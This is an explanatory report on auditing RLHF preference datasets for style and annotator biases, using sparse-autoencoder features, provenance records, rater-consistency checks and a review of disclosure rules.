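To see how much of the annotators' behaviour the features capture, the team used the features to predict choices and compared the results with those of a reward model built on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which A won than to a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The last column shows the features' gain over guessing as a share of the reward model's gain.

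| Dataset | Features | Full embeddings | Reward model | Share of advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

For Arena, a few nameable differences predict votes almost as well as a reward model that reads the full text. For HH-RLHF, they miss most of what the reward model picks up, so a list of its annotators' preferences based on these differences is far from complete. Much of that loss happens before the autoencoder is applied, since even the full embeddings reach only 0.647.

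Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing. One wrote that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". The team had a language model check 5,000 such explanations, and 60.4% mentioned at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Many matches would thus occur by chance, but active features were mentioned more often than that. The check also ignored direction, so an annotator who praised a list and one who complained about it would both count as a match. It shows that the features are relevant to people's choices, but not that the regression has their signs right.

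The team also compared their method with *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025), which has a language model read pairs and propose principles to explain the labels. Of each method's top ten features in five datasets, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 predicted the labels, compared with 28 of the language model's. The language model's principles tended to be general, such as answering with clarity, and they missed the preference for Markdown in Arena.

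Other researchers put sparse autoencoders inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes one such model. One of its features represents structured, analytical content and is associated with human approval. This design helps explain a model's scores, while researchers can use Movva and colleagues' method on a dataset before training a model on it.

### Reversing a thousand labels

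The strongest preference in the Arena data was about content. Voters tended to reject answers that refused a request, with a difference of −31 points. In the pairs with the highest values of this feature, they had usually chosen an unsafe answer over a justified refusal. The team reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the highest values, trained a reward model on the result, and tested it on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test that Mire and colleagues translated. Accuracy on the safety part rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. Scores on other subjects, including maths and instruction-following, didn't change detectably.

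This shows that a feature can be used to find the pairs that cause a problem, and that a small number of pairs can have a large effect. The corrected model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the team doesn't report whether deleting the 1,000 pairs would have worked as well as reversing them.

The same correction would be riskier for style. A refusal of a dangerous request is the better answer even if the voter preferred the other one, but a list that won may have been the better answer. Reversing pairs could also overcorrect, as adding counterexamples can. It would be safer to use the feature to find pairs that differ in formatting, check whether their content is equally good, and relabel as ties only the pairs where it is.

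### What the method can miss

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) point out in *From Weights to Words* that the options people choose between usually differ in many ways at once, so it is unclear which difference decided the choice. Movva and colleagues' regressions adjust for length but not for which model wrote each answer. In Arena, this omission probably inflates the estimated effect of Markdown, because stronger models may also format more. LMSYS's own regression from August 2024 adjusted for the models' strength. By its weights, an answer with one standard deviation more lists, headings and bold text would win only about 52% of the time, compared with about 60% here. The two analyses used different votes and measures of formatting, so model strength may explain only part of the gap.

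The features also leave out the prompt, so they can show that lists usually win, but not whether they win for recipes and lose for letters of condolence. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability have a difference of −34 points. Hostility to the subject is an unlikely reason, because three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The team read the pairs and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these data could still learn to penalise answers that emphasise sustainability where it is relevant.

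Including the prompt in the embeddings raised the average AUC by less than 0.01, although the gain in HH-RLHF was 0.027. This suggests that the prompt adds little to overall prediction, but a preference could still reverse for a small group of requests without changing the average much.

Rare features may not appear. With 32 features and about four active per pair, the average feature is active in one pair in eight. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct all the pairs as accurately as possible, and using a feature for a difference that occurs in one pair in a thousand improves overall accuracy very little. On Community Alignment, raising the number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct, describable features from 24 to 72, so the smaller setting misses some.

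None of the features listed for the seven datasets describes a dialect. Mire and colleagues found very little African American English in the training data of public reward models, so its absence from the lists isn't evidence that annotators treat it fairly. An auditor interested in dialect would do better to name it in advance and have a model or a speaker of the dialect search for it, as the team did with their 12 shared features. If the search found no pairs in which only one answer used the dialect, the auditor would have to commission new answers before measuring a preference.

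## Records of who wrote and labelled the data

An automatic search like Movva and colleagues' can show that answers with lists are preferred in a dataset, but not whether the cause is the annotators' taste, their instructions or the model that wrote the answers. To find the cause, an auditor needs a provenance record, which documents who or what wrote, labelled and filtered each part of the data. Few datasets have one that is detailed enough. The Nigerian explanation of "delve", for example, relies on an inference about who labelled data for Llama 2. A column with each annotator's country would have confirmed or refuted that inference.

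### One answer pair and its record

Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back. One answer is a formal letter with bullet points and the other is a short, casual paragraph. An annotator chooses the letter. The table gives an invented record for this pair.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor could test |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | R-017 | Whether a few people account for most of the lists' wins, and whether R-017 would choose the same way twice |
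| Language background | Nigerian English, Yoruba | Whether groups of annotators choose differently on the same pairs |
| Instructions | Version 3: "prefer well-organised answers" | Whether lists won more often after the instructions changed |
| Generator | Letter: large model. Paragraph: small model | Whether lists still win when one model wrote both answers |
| Judge | A person | Whether people and AI judges choose differently |
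| Filters | Kept because a reward model agreed with the label | Whether lists won as often before filtering |

One row is not enough to show a pattern, but an auditor can use the fields to sort thousands of rows. In the hypothetical 1,000 pairs, lists won 650 times. If they won 250 of the 500 pairs labelled under version 2 of the instructions and 400 of the 500 labelled under version 3, the auditor would have good reason to suspect the new instructions.

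They would be less obvious if the company had also switched to a different group of annotators when it introduced version 3. The record would show both changes, but to separate their effects, the company would have to give some pairs to both groups under the same instructions. The filter field has a similar limit, because testing a filter requires the discarded pairs, or at least a count of how often lists won among them.

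Entries can also be wrong. Skywork's documentation lists the annotator as "Human" for pairs that its developers had labelled by rule. A crowd worker named as the author of a summary may have pasted it from a chatbot.

### Data statements, datasheets and a large audit

Researchers proposed standard forms for describing datasets before chat models became common. Bender and Friedman's data statements (2018) cover why the texts were chosen, the language variety, the demographics of speakers and annotators, the situation in which people produced the language, and the characteristics of the text. Gebru and colleagues' datasheets (2021) cover a dataset's motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance.

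Data statements are more useful for a style audit, since they describe annotators separately from writers and name the variety of English. But both forms describe a dataset as a whole. An auditor who knows only that 40% of annotators were Nigerian can't tell which pairs they labelled, and so can't check whether they chose responses containing "delve" more often than the other annotators did.

Developers also combine datasets, and information gets lost when they do. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 widely used collections, focusing mainly on their licences. More than 70% of the datasets had no specified licence on the popular hosting sites, and the team reduced this to about 30% by going back to the original sources. Of the licences they checked on Hugging Face, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from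 the one the dataset's creators had chosen. Licences often get lost or changed even though they have legal consequences, so information about annotators is unlikely to be preserved any better.

Mahari and colleagues recorded details of each dataset, including its languages, tasks, topics, text sources, licences and the institutions that created it. They also marked collections that contain text generated by OpenAI's models. They list no fields for annotators, labelling instructions or AI judges.

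The audit lists the average answer length and the topics of each dataset. The average answer has 128 characters in the Flan Collection and about 3,000 in LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples. An auditor could use these records to check whether a planned mixture of datasets would pair long answers with particular subjects. The check would be rough, because GPT-4 identified the topics from 100 examples per dataset and the lengths are averages.

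### What PRISM records

PRISM is much closer to the invented record. Kirk and colleagues gave each of their 1,500 participants a pseudonymous identifier that links every rating to a survey. The survey covers age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, country of birth, country of residence, proficiency in English, and the participant's values and experience with chatbots. The dataset also includes the name of the model that wrote each answer. Kirk and colleagues published the wording of the task and deliberately gave no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

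| Field | Data statement | Data Provenance Initiative | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator identifier | No | No | Yes |
| Language background | For the group | No | Proficiency and countries, but not variety of English |
| Instructions | No separate field | No | Yes |
| Generator | No separate field | OpenAI text marked by collection | Model named for each answer |
| Judge | Annotator demographics | No | Participant identified for each rating |

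The gap in the records of language background matters when auditing for dialect. Kirk and colleagues write in their data statement that PRISM probably contains several varieties of English but that information about which ones "is not available". Country of birth is a poor substitute, since someone born in the United States may or may not speak African American English.

The models often exceeded their 50-word limit, and their answers averaged 89 words. An auditor who knew only about the limit would have underestimated how much length varied.

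Kirk and colleagues used the record for a small style audit. Longer answers and answers with numbered lists received higher scores, while answers with line breaks received lower ones. Together with other features, such as refusals, these explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Auditors could also use the participant identifiers to test whether the preference for numbered lists differs between people or countries.

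The team also checked whether participants had followed its instruction not to use chatbots to write their text. One author read 100 samples and consulted a second on uncertain cases, and they judged that people had written all of them. This is a sensible check, but a sample of 100 can't rule out chatbot use in a dataset with thousands of conversations.

Later researchers have reused these profiles, for example in *PRISM-X* (2026), which studies how models can adapt to individual users. Most preference data don't allow this kind of study. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets often include timestamps but don't reliably identify the raters.

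The Olmo 3 documentation, by contrast, describes generators and filters in enough detail to trace many style differences to a particular one. But the preference labels it describes didn't come from people, so it doesn't show how to document human annotators. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them.

### Raters who contradict themselves

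If each rater has an identifier, auditors can check whether a person scores the same response consistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with PRISM in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*. They found 44 cases in which a participant's scores for the same model's identical response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", meaning that the person probably had no real preference.

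The 44 cases don't show how common such changes are, because the team selected them for being inconsistent. The paper's broader figures for similar prompts in PRISM don't establish the rate either, because the main text gives 20% and the appendix gives 55% at the same similarity threshold.

They also examined PluriHarms, in which 100 people each rated how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words:

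| Request | Raters whose two scores differed by more than 30 | Change in the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5% | 0.0 |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 22% | +1.1 |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 24% | −14.9 |

Ghafouri and colleagues treat large differences as evidence that people respond to surface wording. But for the app prompts, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores considerably while the average barely moved, so the wording didn't push people in one direction. This inconsistency adds noise to labels but wouldn't teach a model to prefer one wording. Only the reactor pair shows a clear shift, and its two prompts differ enough that some raters may have thought one request was worse.

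### Filtering the inconsistent raters

To find out what happens when inconsistent raters are left out, the team calculated a ratio for each rater and each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts scored by the same rater}}$$

A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The team averaged each rater's ratios and split the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average.

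The team then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of the raters, rather than from all of them, changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11.

The paper's main text says that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the filtering flips only 17 of 150, or 11%. The higher figure seems to include 11 other prompts whose verdicts flipped for a different reason, which would make the total 28 of 150, or 18.7%.

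Even 11% may overstate the effect for ordinary data. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose borderline prompts for *PluriHarms*, with 64% from the middle of their harm scale. A small change in scores can flip a borderline verdict. Using a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts too, so a random half would be a better comparison than the full group.

The ratio is also a doubtful measure of consistency, because Li and colleagues deliberately included both mild and severe prompts. A rater who gives every self-harm prompt a score of 90 has a ratio of zero for that theme, while one who carefully scores a request for prevention advice at 10 and a request for methods at 95 has a much higher ratio. Filtering by this ratio could therefore remove raters who read closely and keep those who react only to the subject. Asking people to rate the same item twice, as happened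 by accident in PRISM, avoids this problem.

PluriHarms shows that filtering raters can move labels in one direction, though it doesn't concern style directly, because its raters scored prompts instead of choosing between answers. If the raters who passed a consistency check also liked lists more than those who failed, the filter would unintentionally strengthen the preference for lists. An auditor could discover this only if the developers kept the removed ratings.

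The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the ratio, so a record of who the annotators are can't replace repeated items. Their stated reasons can't replace repeated items either, because an explanation written after a choice may not reveal what led to it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers secretly swapped people's preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed.

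### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI once disclosed a fair amount about who labelled its data. Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on instruction training included the labelling instructions and a demographic survey of 19 of the roughly 40 contractors. Filipino and Bangladeshi were the most common nationalities, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. These figures describe the group, so an auditor couldn't use them to link a preference to particular annotators, but they do help in deciding what to check for.

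A more recent document, Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, gives less detail. It mentions that workers on data platforms compare answers and test the model, and it commits the company to fair pay and safe working conditions. It doesn't give the number of workers, their countries or their languages. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the data for the most popular models, and that outsiders don't know how much of the preference data for the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

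### What the law requires

Three legal rules on training data do not require a developer to publish who the annotators were or how style is distributed in the data.

| Rule | Applies to | Closest requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU template for training summaries | General-purpose AI models | Describe the data sources, including synthetic data | In effect since August 2025, with older models due by August 2027 |
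| Article 10 of the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Manage labelling and examine data for certain biases | Applies from December 2027 or in 2028, depending on the system |
| California's AB 2013 | Generative AI available to Californians | Summarise the datasets, including the types of labels | In effect since January 2026 |

The European Commission's template for summarizing training data covers every stage of training, including fine-tuning, and has a question about which models generated synthetic data. The answer could help an auditor trace a phrase or formatting habit to the model that produced it. But the summary describes broad categories of sources, so it wouldn't show which model wrote the chosen answers and which wrote the rejected ones.

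Article 10 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit. Developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, must manage how they collect, annotate and filter data, and look for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. This rule could well cover a hiring tool that marked down African American English, but almost certainly not a preference for bold text. The Act's rules on technical documentation mention datasheets and labelling procedures, but developers prepare those documents for the authorities, not the public.

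An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that it moved the start date for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. An ordinary chat model isn't automatically a high-risk system, so Article 10 may never apply to much of the preference data discussed here.

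AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary that covers, among other things, where the data came from, whether they cleaned or modified the data, and whether they used synthetic data. For labelled datasets, the summary must describe the types of labels. A developer could apparently meet that requirement by writing that annotators marked answers as "chosen" or "rejected", without saying who the annotators were or what instructions they had.

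### The case against fuller records

Privacy is the most serious objection to keeping these records. In a small group of annotators, a person's country, age and religion may be enough to identify them without a name. PRISM carries a further risk because participants also wrote about subjects such as abortion, workplace disputes and intimate relationships. Kirk and colleagues removed names, checked for personal information, obtained consent and prohibited attempts to identify people, but acknowledge that some risk remains.

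Many style audits need less information than PRISM provides. A random identifier for each person, with no demographic details, is enough to check whether a few people account for most of a preference or whether someone contradicts themselves. The identifier reveals less about annotators who only choose between answers than about people who write their own conversations.

Comparing language groups requires personal information, but a developer could publish counts instead of individual records. For example, it could report how often speakers of each variety of English preferred lists under each version of the instructions, and combine groups with fewer than 20 people. Orrick reports that the EU's Digital Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain biases.

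Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Labelling instructions can specify in detail how a model should behave, and competitors could copy them. Lambert adds that data vendors' standard contracts often prohibit customers from releasing what they buy. A company that wanted to publish its records would therefore have to negotiate permission before collection began. But the countries and language backgrounds of a few hundred annotators would reveal little about how to train a model, and OpenAI's publication of its early instructions shows that disclosure is possible.

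Cost is a weaker objection for most fields. A company that pays people by the task already needs to know who did the work, and its software can identify which model generated each answer. The main expense is preserving this information when datasets change hands. Repeated items do cost extra. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each would add $250 to a $5,000 project. The same share of the $500,000 contract that Lambert gives as a smaller example would be $25,000.

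If a developer publishes only counts, auditors can check only the patterns that the developer thought to count. A table of how often responses with lists won would not help someone who later wanted to check the word "delve". The developer could instead keep the full record private and let approved auditors submit scripts that return only totals for large groups. An auditor could then count a new word without seeing any annotator's profile, but would still have to trust that the developer's record was complete.
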